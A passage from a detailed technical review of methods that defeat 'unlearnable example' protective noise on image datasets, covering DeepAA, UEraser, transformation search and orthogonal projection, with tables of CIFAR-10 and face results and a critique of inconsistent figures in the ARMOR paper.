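| Fast AutoAugment | 32.27% | 30% | 18.94% | 7% |
| DeepAA | 39.92% | 44% | 58.06% | 71% |

Gong and colleagues don't discuss the jump to 71%. The two learned methods may have used policies from different sources, such as one found on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10.

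In some other cases, high accuracy with augmentation is little evidence that augmentation undid the noise, because the noise hardly protected the data in the first place. TAP left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 64.00%, compared with 71.84% for clean data, and NTGA left accuracy on faces at 87.54%, compared with 93.59%.

### Class-wise noise, and owners who protect only some classes

The augmentations that Huang and colleagues tried in 2021 recovered at most 8% of the accuracy lost to class-wise error-minimizing noise. On CIFAR-10, DeepAA recovered 36% of the loss for ResNet-18, raising its accuracy from 12.21% to 41.45%, and between 27% and 48% for the other four networks. Unlike mixup, DeepAA's sequence of rotations and colour changes does not preserve the link between a class's noise pattern and its share of the label.

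Class-wise noise still resisted augmentation better than sample-wise noise, especially on large images. With DeepAA, ResNet-18 recovered 29% of the lost accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and 20% on faces under class-wise noise, compared with 71% and 45% under sample-wise noise.

Gong and colleagues also protected only some of the classes, which is closer to what happens when a few people protect all of their own photos. The table gives accuracy on clean test images from the protected classes, with sample-wise error-minimizing noise:

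| Protected classes | Without augmentation | With DeepAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 7.65% | 50.80% |
| 5 of 10 | 2.96% | 26.19% |
| 8 of 10 | 1.48% | 13.20% |
| 40 of 200 people (VGG-Face) | 9.77% | 77.89% |
| 100 of 200 people | 1.11% | 72.55% |
| 160 of 200 people | 0.01% | 48.94% |

In these results, DeepAA helps the trainer most when few people use protective noise. A network trained on 160 unprotected faces learns good general features for faces, and DeepAA may only need to weaken the noise enough for the network to apply those features to the 40 protected ones.

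On CIFAR-10 with DeepAA, accuracy on the protected classes was, oddly, much lower when eight of the ten classes were protected (13.20%) than when all ten were (56.05%). A plausible reason is that when only two classes lack noise in training, the network can learn to put any image without noise into one of those two, including the clean test images from the other eight. It can't learn this shortcut when all ten classes carry noise.

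The face results need some caution, because DeepAA's effects in this experiment are hard to believe. With error-maximizing noise on 40 people, DeepAA lowered accuracy on the protected faces from 74.55% to 47.17%, but with the same noise on all 200 people, it raised accuracy from 69.88% to 89.65%.

### Two sets of numbers for the same face experiments

A more serious problem affects the face results for the other four augmentation methods. *ARMOR* reports them twice, once in an early table that covers only error-minimizing noise and REM, and again in a later table that adds TAP, NTGA and the paper's own noise. The two tables describe the same experiments but disagree in all eight places where they overlap on faces:

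| Augmentation | Error-minimizing, early table | Error-minimizing, later table | REM, early table | REM, later table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 47.96% | 7.96% | 36.76% | 6.76% |
| Feature distillation | 38.65% | 8.65% | 27.34% | 7.34% |
| PuzzleMix | 48.78% | 8.78% | 35.87% | 5.87% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 40.08% | 20.08% | 35.74% | 15.74% |

Every gap is exactly 20, 30 or 40 points. Repeating the training can't explain this, since two unrelated results would match in their last three digits only about one time in a thousand. At least one of the tables must contain wrong numbers, but the paper doesn't indicate which.

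Without augmentation, accuracy on faces was 1.46% with error-minimizing noise and 3.21% with REM. Mixup recovers 50% of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise according to the early table, but 7% according to the later one.

The lower numbers seem more plausible. Gong and colleagues state that DeepAA raises accuracy the most, and its 42.63% on faces with error-minimizing noise is well above everything in the later table but below the early table's figures for Mixup and PuzzleMix. The lower numbers also resemble the results on Mini-ImageNet, where the same four methods added between three and six points. Neither argument is conclusive, and settling the matter would take the original training logs. In May 2025 the computer science bibliography dblp listed *ARMOR* only as a preprint, and there doesn't seem to be a later published version that corrects the tables.

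There are several smaller inconsistencies, and some of them affect the conclusions:

- For TAP on Mini-ImageNet, the later table gives DeepAA 63.26%, the best of the five methods. Elsewhere the paper gives 37.69%, which would make it the worst, and lists 63.26% as the result for the untargeted version of TAP. The lower figure is probably right, and it fits DeepAA's weak result against TAP on CIFAR-10.
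- For REM on Mini-ImageNet, PuzzleMix has an accuracy of 64.95%, or 78% of the loss recovered. The other four methods range from 36% to 45% accuracy, and PuzzleMix recovered only 5% of the loss to error-minimizing noise on the same images. The text mentions several cases above 60% for PuzzleMix and Fast AutoAugment against these two noises, but this is the only one. It may be correct, since PuzzleMix also reached 60.64% against TAP on Mini-ImageNet, but a single unexplained result is weak evidence.
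- On the two datasets with large images, one table puts the DeepAA results under the wrong network names. It lists 58.06% for VGG-16, for example, where the other tables have ResNet-18. One accuracy in the same table is 50.38% instead of the 60.78% given elsewhere, and 50.38% happens to be a result for REM on CIFAR-10.
- The paper gives 8/255 as the perturbation budget for every noise. But its results for its own noise on faces match the ones it lists separately for a budget of 16/255, so the budget of the older noises on faces is uncertain too.

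The main CIFAR-10 results hold despite these problems. The figures for the five methods agree wherever the tables overlap, and DeepAA's effect on error-minimizing noise and REM appears in all five networks. NTGA's weakness against learned policies and feature distillation also holds, since it appears on CIFAR-100 too. On faces, the tables consistently show that DeepAA restores much of the lost accuracy, but the figures for the other four methods are unusable. DeepAA's reputation as the strongest of the five comes from its results against error-minimizing noise, REM and NTGA, and its results against TAP don't support it.

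### Why Mixup did so much less than in 2021

Mixup gave 33.65% accuracy on error-minimizing noise in 2025, but 58.51% in 2021. Both tests used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and sample-wise noise with the same budget, but in the 2025 test Gong and colleagues trained for longer and at a higher learning rate. That might have given the network more opportunity to learn the noise.

Two other studies make it possible to check:

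| Study | Epochs | Initial learning rate | Without Mixup | With Mixup | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 60 | 0.025 | 19.93% | 58.51% | 51% |
| Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023 | 60 | 0.025 | 21.05% | 32.83% | 16% |
| *ARMOR*, 2025 | 100 | 0.1 | 25.08% | 33.65% | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | 0.1 | 24.82% | 48.26% | 35% |

The two studies with 60 epochs of training differ by 26 points and the two with 100 epochs by 15, so neither training length nor learning rate can be the main cause. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, was five times as strong in 2025 as in 2026 and might explain some of the 15-point gap.

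The strength of the mixing is another possible explanation, but *ARMOR*, like the 2021 paper, doesn't report α. If Gong and colleagues had simply used a weak form of Mixup, it should have done little against every noise. But their version was less effective than the 2026 one only against error-minimizing noise, and it did better against the other three. It recovered 11% of the loss to REM and 16% of the loss to TAP, compared with 2% for each in 2026. For NTGA it recovered 18%, while the 2026 figure was −21%, meaning that Mixup made accuracy worse.

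This suggests that the difference comes from the noise itself. Gong and colleagues improved their noise in rounds of 10 steps and stopped at a surrogate error rate of 10%, compared with 20 steps and 1% in 2021. Their thresholds for sample-wise and class-wise noise are the reverse of the original ones, though this could be an error in the write-up. Liu and colleagues generated their noise with the original code, and their result is closer to the one from 2021.

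We can only guess how the settings would produce this effect. A surrogate that stops training early has mostly learned simple patterns shared by a whole class, so its noise may vary less from image to image, which would help it survive Mixup. This would also explain why Fast AutoAugment gave almost the same accuracy in both studies, 42.70% in 2021 and 44.00% in 2025, since its operations don't depend on how similar the perturbations are. It would explain the low result from Liu, Zhao and Larson only if their noise was similarly uniform.

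Mixup did better than Fast AutoAugment by 16 points in 2021 but worse by 10 points in 2025, so it isn't clear which works better on error-minimizing noise. Someone could test this directly with little compute by generating the noise with both sets of settings and training one network on each, with the same Mixup code and a few values of α.

### The claim to be first

Gong and colleagues write in *ARMOR* that, as far as they know, they are the first to reveal that augmentation threatens protected data. But Huang and colleagues had already tested Mixup and Fast AutoAugment, two of the five methods, in an appendix to their 2021 paper. Their Mixup result is slightly higher than the 56.05% DeepAA reached on the same type of noise.

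*ARMOR* cites that work and *Going Grayscale*, which restored accuracy to 90% in 2021 by removing colour. *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023) had already proposed augmentations designed to defeat protective noise. Gong and colleagues added broader measurements, including results for DeepAA, for large images and for datasets where only some classes carry noise.

Gong and colleagues also interpret similar accuracies differently. They describe accuracies a little above 60% as severe damage to the protection, while Huang and colleagues considered their noise fairly robust at 58.51%. The disagreement is partly about what protection is for. At 56% accuracy, a network misclassifies 44 images in 100, compared with 6 for one trained on clean data, so a company that wants a working product would still have reason to avoid the protected images. But the protection has clearly failed if the owner wants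 a network to learn nothing from their photos.

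## UEraser: training on the augmented copy with the highest loss

Augmentation can recover far more accuracy than DeepAA's 56% on error-minimizing noise. In March 2023, nearly two years before *ARMOR*, Tianrui Qin and colleagues described UEraser in *Learning the Unlearnable*. A ResNet-18 trained with it on fully protected CIFAR-10 reached 93.38% accuracy. A slower version reached 95.24%, slightly above their result for ordinary training on clean data.

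UEraser makes several versions of each image with a chain of strong random transformations, then trains on the version with the highest loss. Selecting the highest-loss version is the more novel idea, but most of the recovered accuracy comes from the strong transformations.

### Picking the hardest copy

Adversarial training searches for the small pixel change that raises the loss the most. UEraser searches for the augmentation that does so:

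min over θ of the average over i of [ max over T in A of L(f(T(x̂ᵢ); θ), yᵢ) ]

Here x̂ᵢ is a protected image, T is one particular chain of transformations, and A is the set of all possible chains. Nobody can try them all, so the algorithm samples a few:

1. For each image in a batch, draw K random chains and apply them. K is normally 5.
2. Run the K copies through the current network and compute the loss on each.
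3. Keep only the highest loss for each image, average these over the batch, and update the weights to lower that average.
4. After a warm-up (50 epochs for CIFAR-10), draw a single chain per image for the rest of training.

Suppose five copies of a protected cat photo have losses of 0.05, 0.30, 2.10, 0.08 and 0.60. In four of them, the noise still leads the network to predict "cat". In the copy with a loss of 2.10, the network gives "cat" a probability of about 12%, little better than guessing among ten classes, so the transformations have probably disrupted the noise. UEraser trains on that copy alone. A random choice would pick it only one time in five, and the other four copies have an average loss of 0.26, so training on them would change the network little.

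If a random chain disrupts the noise with probability p, at least one of K chains does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 5, a 20% chance rises to 67%, but a 90% chance can only rise to nearly 100%. Picking the hardest copy should therefore help most against noise that the transformations rarely disrupt.

UEraser's rule is the opposite of Fast AutoAugment's, which selects transformations that keep the loss low and so might preserve the noise. A high loss doesn't prove that the noise is gone, though, since the loss may be high because a transformation has hidden the object in the image.

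Qin and colleagues return to single draws after the warm-up to save time. Their UEraser-Lite variant uses single draws throughout training, while UEraser-Max always trains on the augmented copy with the highest loss.

### Changes far larger than a pixel budget

The chain has three parts. PlasmaTransform changes brightness and contrast unevenly across the image, following a random fractal pattern. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength. ChannelShuffle puts the red, green and blue channels in a random order with probability one half. One of the six possible orders is the original, so about 42% of copies have different colours.

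Adversarial training typically changes a colour value by at most 4 or 8 levels. Shuffling the colour channels can turn a pixel of (200, 60, 40) into (40, 200, 60), which changes the red value by 160 levels. A person can still recognise a cat in the shuffled image because its outline hasn't moved. Noise that a data owner optimises to survive every change of up to 4 levels may therefore not survive shuffling.

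REM is that kind of noise, and in the March 2023 results adversarial training reached 49.17% accuracy on it, compared with 91.02% for UEraser. Much of this gap comes from the small radius used for adversarial training, 4/255. When Zhu and colleagues tried several radii on REM, accuracy was 46.01% at 4/255 and 76.69% at 6/255. A shorter workshop version of *Learning the Unlearnable*, also from 2023, reports 82.87% for adversarial training, which reduces UEraser's lead from 42 points to 8.

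### Results on CIFAR-10 and other data

These are the March 2023 results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training on clean data gave 94.78%.

| Noise | Ordinary training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser | Share recovered by UEraser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21.24% | 90.78% | 93.38% | 98% | 86.24% |
| REM | 33.12% | 85.49% | 91.02% | 94% | 49.17% |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 14.95% | 84.92% | 85.07% | 88% | 80.15% |
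| AR | 12.04% | 92.08% | 93.16% | 98% | 81.28% |

The workshop version tests UEraser on three more noises. UEraser raised accuracy from 18.15% to 84.41% on NTGA, from 7.32% to 84.17% on TAP and from 15.20% to 73.22% on one-pixel noise. The workshop version also reports a lower result for UEraser on autoregressive noise, 88.64% instead of 93.16%, without explaining the change.

A more important revision changed the results for image shortcut squeezing. The March version reports 78.05% for the method's best filter on error-minimizing noise, 15 points behind UEraser. The workshop version reports 92.27%, one point behind UEraser and close to the 93% that Liu, Zhao and Larson had reported for grayscale. On REM, the revised figure of 91.34% is slightly above UEraser's. Against these two noises, a trainer who knew to remove colour could therefore do about as well as UEraser with much less computation.

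UEraser also worked on other datasets with small images. Against error-minimizing noise, it reached 71.14% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 91.22% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 71.47% on images from 100 ImageNet classes shrunk to 32×32 pixels. It recovered between 88% and 94% of the accuracy lost to the noise. Larger noise weakened UEraser only gradually. When Qin and colleagues tripled the noise budget to 24/255, which makes the noise much easier to see, it still reached 84.59% on CIFAR-10.

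In another experiment, they protected only the trucks in CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network recognised 40 of 1,000 clean test trucks and misclassified 674 as cars. After training with UEraser, it recognised 898.

Another experiment started from a network already trained on ImageNet, as many developers would. Fine-tuning it on protected CIFAR-10 gave 66% accuracy even without UEraser, compared with 22% for a network trained from scratch. With UEraser, the fine-tuned network reached about 95%.

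### Strong transformations versus picking the highest loss

*Learning the Unlearnable* reports results for parts of the chain on error-minimizing noise, which show how much each part matters:

| Transformations added to crops and flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.24% |
| PlasmaTransform | 29.48% |
| TrivialAugment | 48.81% |
| PlasmaTransform and TrivialAugment | 48.05% |
| PlasmaTransform and ChannelShuffle | 62.17% |
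| TrivialAugment and ChannelShuffle | 69.24% |
| All three | 90.78% |
| All three, with the highest loss of five during warm-up | 93.38% |

Removing ChannelShuffle from the full chain lowers accuracy by 43 points, removing TrivialAugment lowers it by 29, and removing PlasmaTransform lowers it by 22. ChannelShuffle's large effect fits the other evidence that this noise depends heavily on colour.

The effects of the augmentations also depend on one another. PlasmaTransform adds nothing to TrivialAugment alone, but adds 22 points when ChannelShuffle is also used. This is probably because the network relies on whatever part of the noise remains usable, so disturbing the brightness pattern achieves little while the colour pattern still predicts the label.

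Picking the highest loss appears to add another 2.6 points, but training length matters as well:

| Method, error-minimizing noise | 200 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| UEraser-Lite | 90.78% | 94.19% |
| UEraser | 93.38% | 94.83% |
| UEraser-Max | 92.12% | 95.24% |

After 300 epochs, training on one augmented copy per image recovers 73 of the 74 accuracy points that UEraser-Max recovers. Drawing more copies doesn't reliably help UEraser-Max. At 300 epochs, its accuracy was highest with three copies per image, at 95.85%, and was 94.57% with ten. These accuracies are reported without a spread between runs, so differences of a point may be chance.

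Picking the highest loss matters more against the synthetic noise from Yu and colleagues. After 200 epochs, UEraser-Lite reached 84.92% accuracy, UEraser 85.07% and UEraser-Max 91.79%. The noise's uniform patches may survive most random chains, in which case five draws are much more likely than one to include a chain that disrupts the noise. The warm-up alone added almost nothing, perhaps because the network went back to using the shortcut once the single draws began.

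### The cost of training

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 converges in about 60 epochs, but UEraser-Lite needs more than 150 because the images vary so much. Counting all its copies, each image passes through the network about 60 times in ordinary training, 200 times in UEraser-Lite, about 400 times in UEraser, and 1,500 times in UEraser-Max, which runs for 300 epochs. UEraser-Max needs about as much computation per epoch as adversarial training with five search steps, but it can process the five copies in parallel, while each adversarial step depends on the previous one.

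For error-minimizing noise, training for longer with single draws, as UEraser-Lite does, seems to be a better use of computation than the extra copies. UEraser-Lite reached 94.19% in 300 epochs, while UEraser reached 93.38% in 200. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the two runs took similar amounts of computation, equivalent to about 900 forward passes per image for UEraser-Lite and 800 for UEraser.

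Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, ran the released UEraser code to train six networks on data with error-minimizing noise. UEraser took 1.51 hours on average, compared with 0.71 hours for ordinary training and 5.30 hours for adversarial training.

UEraser also reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly. UEraser-Lite lowered clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.78% to 93.94%, and UEraser lowered it to 93.66%, while strong JPEG lowered it by about nine points. A trainer who isn't sure whether a dataset contains protective noise could use UEraser as a precaution.

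### An owner who anticipates UEraser

A data owner who knows about UEraser can optimise the noise through the same transformations:

min over δ and θ of the average over i of L(f(T(xᵢ + δᵢ); θ), yᵢ)

If the owner also picks T to maximize the loss, the objective has the same min-min-max form as REM, with augmentations in place of small pixel changes. Qin and colleagues first tried this with error-minimizing noise and various parts of the chain. The most effective combination lowered UEraser's accuracy from 93.38% to 89.07%, and they concluded that adapting the noise hardly helps.

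The workshop version of *Learning the Unlearnable* contains a tougher test, in which the owner uses UEraser-Lite or UEraser-Max while making the noise:

| Owner's method | Ordinary training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser | UEraser-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error-minimizing noise | 21.21% | 90.78% | 93.38% | 95.24% |
| Noise made with UEraser-Lite | 29.36% | 81.24% | 87.68% | 89.55% |
| Noise made with UEraser-Max | 35.24% | 60.15% | 71.04% | 80.28% |

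Noise made with UEraser-Max lowers UEraser's accuracy by 22 points and UEraser-Lite's by 31. It also protects less well against ordinary training, where accuracy rises by 14 points. Against this noise, UEraser-Max is 20 points more accurate than UEraser-Lite, so picking the highest loss matters much more than it does against standard noise. This fits the earlier reasoning that extra draws help most when few chains disrupt the noise.

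Qin and colleagues suggest that adapting is hard partly because cropping and shifting can confine the noise to part of the image. Huang and colleagues' patch experiments make this less convincing, because class-wise noise on a randomly placed quarter of each image still kept accuracy below 20%. The variety of colour changes is probably a bigger obstacle, since the noise has to predict the label under all of them with a budget of only 8 levels.

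### APBench

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) implements nine noises, eight countermeasures and four conventional augmentations in one code base to compare them under the same conditions. The preprint came out in August 2023 and the journal version in 2024. The same group developed UEraser, so the benchmark is not an independent test of it.

The preprint's CIFAR-10 results include AVATAR, which adds random noise to each image and then restores it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Training on clean data gave 94.32% accuracy.

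| Noise | Crops and flips | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| REM | 17.47% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
| NTGA | 22.76% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% |
| TAP | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
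| AR | 11.74% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
| One-pixel | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |

UEraser-Max had the highest accuracy on seven of the nine noises, including two that the table leaves out. Its main advantage is that the trainer doesn't need to know which noise the owner used. Grayscale nearly matched it on error-minimizing noise and REM, but failed on TAP and one-pixel noise. JPEG also worked on every noise and takes far less computation, but its accuracy was 13 to 18 points lower on error-minimizing noise, NTGA and the synthetic noise.

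The benchmark also tested Mixup, on which studies disagree. Mixup reached 31.14% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, which recovered 14% of the lost accuracy. This is close to the low results from 2023 and 2025 and far below the 51% that Huang and colleagues found.

UEraser-Max was much less effective on full-size images. On 100 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels, it raised accuracy from 2.94% to 44.07% with error-minimizing noise and from 3.66% to 42.14% with REM, while training on clean data gave 72.44%. It therefore recovered 59% and 56% of the accuracy lost to the noise. The earlier ImageNet test recovered 88%, but it used shrunken images and about six times as many. On the full-size images with error-minimizing noise, UEraser-Max still did better than grayscale, which reached 12.20%, and JPEG, which reached 31.73%.

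### Tests by other groups

Two other groups have run UEraser on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and both got lower accuracies than its developers:

| Noise | *Learning the Unlearnable* | Zhu and colleagues | Dang, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 93.38% | 86.37% | 86.11% |
| REM | 91.02% | 78.39% | 67.48% |
| NTGA | 84.41% | 82.15% | – |
| AR | 93.16%, later 88.64% | 87.21% | 74.22% |
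| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 85.07% | – | 80.58% |
| TAP | 84.17% | – | 51.13% |
| One-pixel | 73.22% | – | 69.75% |

The two outside results for error-minimizing noise are nearly the same, about seven points below the original result. UEraser recovers most of the accuracy lost to that noise, but whether it matches training on clean data seems to depend on the training settings. Qin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, and longer training helped considerably in their own experiments.

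TAP has the largest gap, at 33 points. Zhu and colleagues found that UEraser was similarly weak against error-maximizing noise, reaching only 47.46% accuracy. Their version of this noise held ordinary training to 7.19%, unlike the weak version in *ARMOR*. TAP and error-maximizing noise both come from fully trained surrogates, so they tend to be fine textures that colour changes don't remove. This makes the low outside results easier to explain than the high original one.

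In the same comparison by Zhu and colleagues, image shortcut squeezing reached 84.36% on error-maximizing noise and also beat UEraser on REM and NTGA. A trainer who doesn't know which noise was used might therefore do better to try both methods, if a few clean images are available to compare them.

### Two related pipelines

Zhu and colleagues found that a two-layer network can fit 99.77% of CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise but only 57.33% of clean ones, so high training accuracy reveals the noise. They looked for strong augmentations that would remove this difference and found them in contrastive learning, which trains networks without labels. They combined random resized crops, flips, colour jitter (random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) and occasional grayscale. With these augmentations, the network fits about 27% of the images whether or not they carry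 the noise.

A ResNet-18 trained with these augmentations reached 75.62% accuracy on error-minimizing noise and 79.21% on REM. Reducing the colour changes to a fifth of their normal strength lowered accuracy on error-minimizing noise to 44.69%.

Zhu and colleagues then added adversarial noise to the images before augmenting them. They computed the noise only once, with a two-layer network, which made the procedure more than three times as fast as adversarial training. The noise alone left accuracy at 10.72%, but combined with the augmentations it gave 88.01% on error-minimizing noise. Adding the noise made no difference on REM, and on error-maximizing noise the combination reached only 61.19%. Reversing the added noise, so that it lowered the two-layer network's loss, raised accuracy there to 74.36%, presumably because it cancelled part of the owner's noise.

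Dang, Hu and colleagues instead changed how the network learns, and used augmentation as a supplement. They noticed that test accuracy on protected data rises for the first few epochs and then collapses, as the network switches from learning the images' content to learning the noise. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 on data with error-minimizing noise. Its accuracy peaked at 40.80% and ended at 10.09%.

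Their method, progressive staged training, is designed to prevent the switch. After each epoch it measures how tightly the network's internal representations cluster by class, since noise produces tight clusters early. If the clusters are too tight, the method restores the network from the previous epoch and lowers the learning rate, starting with the layers nearest the image. Applying colour jitter to 80% of images and grayscale to 20% also makes the noise harder to learn. A final round of fine-tuning uses the same augmentations.

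| Training method, ResNet-18 | Clean data | Error-minimizing | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.41% | 19.93% | 21.86% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter and grayscale | 93.20% | 60.03% | 55.62% |
| Staged | 82.43% | 58.63% | 82.11% |
| Staged, with colour jitter and grayscale | 86.62% | 80.18% | 77.08% |
| Staged, with both and fine-tuning | 93.79% | 87.05% | 78.86% |

On error-minimizing noise, the colour changes and the staged schedule each recover a little over half of the lost accuracy, and together they recover much more. On REM, the schedule works better without the colour changes. On TAP, the full method reached 85.08%, compared with 51.13% for UEraser in the same group's tests. Controlling when each layer learns may therefore help against noise that colour changes do not remove.

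## Searching for transformations that break a given noise

UEraser applies the same transformations to every dataset, whatever the noise. A trainer could instead search for transformations that break a particular noise, but would need a way to tell whether a transformation is working. Hapuarachchi and colleagues used accuracy on clean test images. Dang and colleagues used the loss of a network trained on the protected images, which a trainer can always compute.

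### Adding transformed copies one at a time

Dang and colleagues describe the earlier search as a test of every sequence of three operations from a set of five, or 5³ = 125 combinations. The revised version of the 2024 paper by Hapuarachchi and colleagues describes a greedy search, which needs far fewer training runs:

1. Train a network on the protected images and measure its accuracy on clean test images.
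2. Apply one transformation to all the protected images and add the results to the training set as extra copies.
3. Train again. Keep the new copies if accuracy rose, and discard them if it didn't.
4. Repeat with the next transformation until accuracy reaches a target, such as 85%.

The training set can grow to at most six times its original size. As written, the algorithm compares each result with the previous one, even if it rejected the previous transformation. If three transformations in a row gave 60%, 50% and 55%, it would keep the third because 55% is higher than 50%, even though the training set had already reached 60% without it.

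The search uses six main operations. Erosion replaces each colour value with the lowest value in a small window around it, and dilation replaces it with the highest. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels. Thresholding sets every value above a cutoff to the maximum and the rest to zero, and inverse thresholding does the opposite. Channel manipulation overwrites colour channels, for example by copying blue into all three, which gives a grey image. The search also uses random rotations, shifts, zooms and flips.

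Blurring and copying a colour channel are both linear, because applying either to a protected image gives the transformed content plus the transformed noise. Hapuarachchi and colleagues nevertheless call these transformations nonlinear and expect them to work where linear methods fail. The search selected channel manipulation for all thirteen noises in the study. For NTGA, the only other transformations it selected were the rotations, zooms and similar changes, so nonlinearity can't have defeated that noise.

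Erosion and dilation probably help against fine textures, because taking the lowest or highest value in a window scrambles noise that changes from pixel to pixel. Noise that adds 5 to every pixel in the window survives, since the lowest and highest values both rise by 5. Channel manipulation complements these operations by disrupting smooth colour patterns.

The original protected images stay in the training set with their noise intact, but this should do less harm than one might expect. In Huang and colleagues' 2021 tests, a network reached 86.85% accuracy when only a fifth of its training images were clean. Here the transformed copies make up about two thirds or more of the training set, so the network can learn from them even if some still carry usable noise.

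### Results on thirteen noises

Hapuarachchi and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiments on VGG networks pretrained on ImageNet. They compared their method with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' orthogonal projection, which removes from each image the directions that a linear classifier uses.

Several of the noises are new here. DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the noise. Hypocritical noise resembles error-minimizing noise but uses a fully trained surrogate. The other new ones are self-ensemble protection (SEP), entangled features (EntF), TensorClog and provably unlearnable examples (PUE). The first column of accuracies comes from the papers that introduced the noises.

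| Noise | Published accuracy | Pretrained network alone | With selected transformations | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 40% | 39.24% | 87.38% | 61.54% |
| DeepConfuse | 29% | 30.68% | 86.93% | 75.28% |
| Error-minimizing | 20% | 28.62% | 85.26% | 69.18% |
| Error-maximizing | 6% | – | 90.75% | 75.57% |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 13% | 42.7% | 88.49% | 87.90% |
| AR | 11% | – | 85.66% | 25.59% |
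| One-pixel | 15% | – | 87.76% | 88.10% |
| SEP | 23% | 83.81% | 88.27% | 87.28% |
| EntF | 71% | – | 87.27% | 85.67% |
| REM | 27% | – | 86.21% | 34.78% |
| Hypocritical | 19% | 79.77% | 89.68% | 89.10% |
| TensorClog | 48% | 83.53% | 90.01% | 88.05% |
| PUE | 11% | 52.36% | 85.89% | 90.09% |

The transformations did better than projection on eleven of the thirteen noises. The two were practically equal on one-pixel noise, and projection was four points better on PUE. Projection's 90.09% on PUE nearly matches the 90.16% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got from projecting clean images, so it seems to have removed almost all the noise that affected accuracy.

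The comparison is unfair to projection, though, because Hapuarachchi and colleagues ran projection with an untrained ResNet-18. Pretraining alone brought accuracy to between 80% and 84% on SEP, hypocritical noise and TensorClog, and the transformations added at most ten points. The evidence that the transformations help is much stronger for NTGA, DeepConfuse, error-minimizing and synthetic noise, where they added between 46 and 57 points to the same pretrained network.

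The gap between the two methods is largest on autoregressive noise, at 60 points, but the paper gives no result for the pretrained network alone. Hapuarachchi and Xiong later trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on several of these noises without any countermeasure. It reached 57.95% on autoregressive noise and 52.88% on REM, so pretraining may explain much of the gap.

The search may have been unnecessary for two of the noises, EntF and TensorClog. In the same paper's tests of conventional augmentation, Mixup gave 93.36% accuracy on EntF and 92.77% on TensorClog, better than the selected transformations. EntF's published 71% comes from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy by itself.

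Hapuarachchi and colleagues also ran AVATAR, which cleans images with a diffusion model. It beat their transformations on eleven noises but reached only 36.00% on autoregressive noise. In *APBench*, Qin and colleagues got 88.60% with AVATAR on that noise, so the low figure may reflect a problem with the run.

The method also worked outside CIFAR-10. On MNIST (handwritten digits), NTGA limited accuracy to 17.50%, and a combination of thresholding, JPEG and small rotations raised it to 98.64%, the same as with clean data. Thresholding suits these images because most pixels are close to black or white, so small changes rarely push them across the cutoff. On photos of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, with noise that doesn't depend on the class labels, accuracy rose from 46.39% to 73.54%. Clean data gave 84.98%, so the transformations recovered 70% of the lost accuracy.

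### Where orthogonal projection works

Projection needs only one linear classifier in addition to ordinary training, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by about four points. It works when the classifier's weights capture the noise. For example, with one-pixel noise, the weights identify the altered pixels, and projection reached 87.94% accuracy, compared with 11.77% for adversarial training.

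On TAP, REM and autoregressive noise, the weights look much like those from clean images, so projection removes some of the content and leaves most of the noise. Accuracy was 14.74% on TAP and 25.83% on REM, both within seven points of the results without projection.

The method removes one direction for every class, so it does more damage when there are many classes. On clean CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.14% to 26.78%. Accuracy was higher, at 41.83%, on CIFAR-100 with class-wise error-minimizing noise, presumably because the classifier relied on the noise, so projection removed less of the content.

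### What the clean test images are for

Hapuarachchi and colleagues specify that the trainer may use clean test images only for evaluation, not for training. But they used accuracy on those images to choose the transformations and to guide the window sizes, learning rate and number of epochs, so they evaluated the method on the same images that had helped them choose it.

The resulting statistical bias is probably small. At 87% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the random choice of test images gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.34 points. Picking the best of 50 equally good settings would inflate the score by about 0.8 points, and by less if the settings tend to fail on the same images. That inflation can't explain gains of 50 points, but it is larger than the method's lead over projection on synthetic and hypocritical noise.

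Choosing the number of epochs is a bigger problem. Networks often learn some content from protected images before they switch to learning the noise, so stopping at the right moment is itself a countermeasure. The chosen settings were 80 epochs for error-minimizing noise and 10 epochs at a low learning rate for autoregressive noise. Someone training without clean images wouldn't know when to stop, because accuracy on the protected data keeps rising.

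A trainer would need labeled clean images from the same classes as the protected ones. A few hundred would be enough to tell a transformation that gives 30% accuracy from one that gives 85%, since with 500 images the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is at most 2.2 points. Distinguishing 86% from 87% would take thousands.

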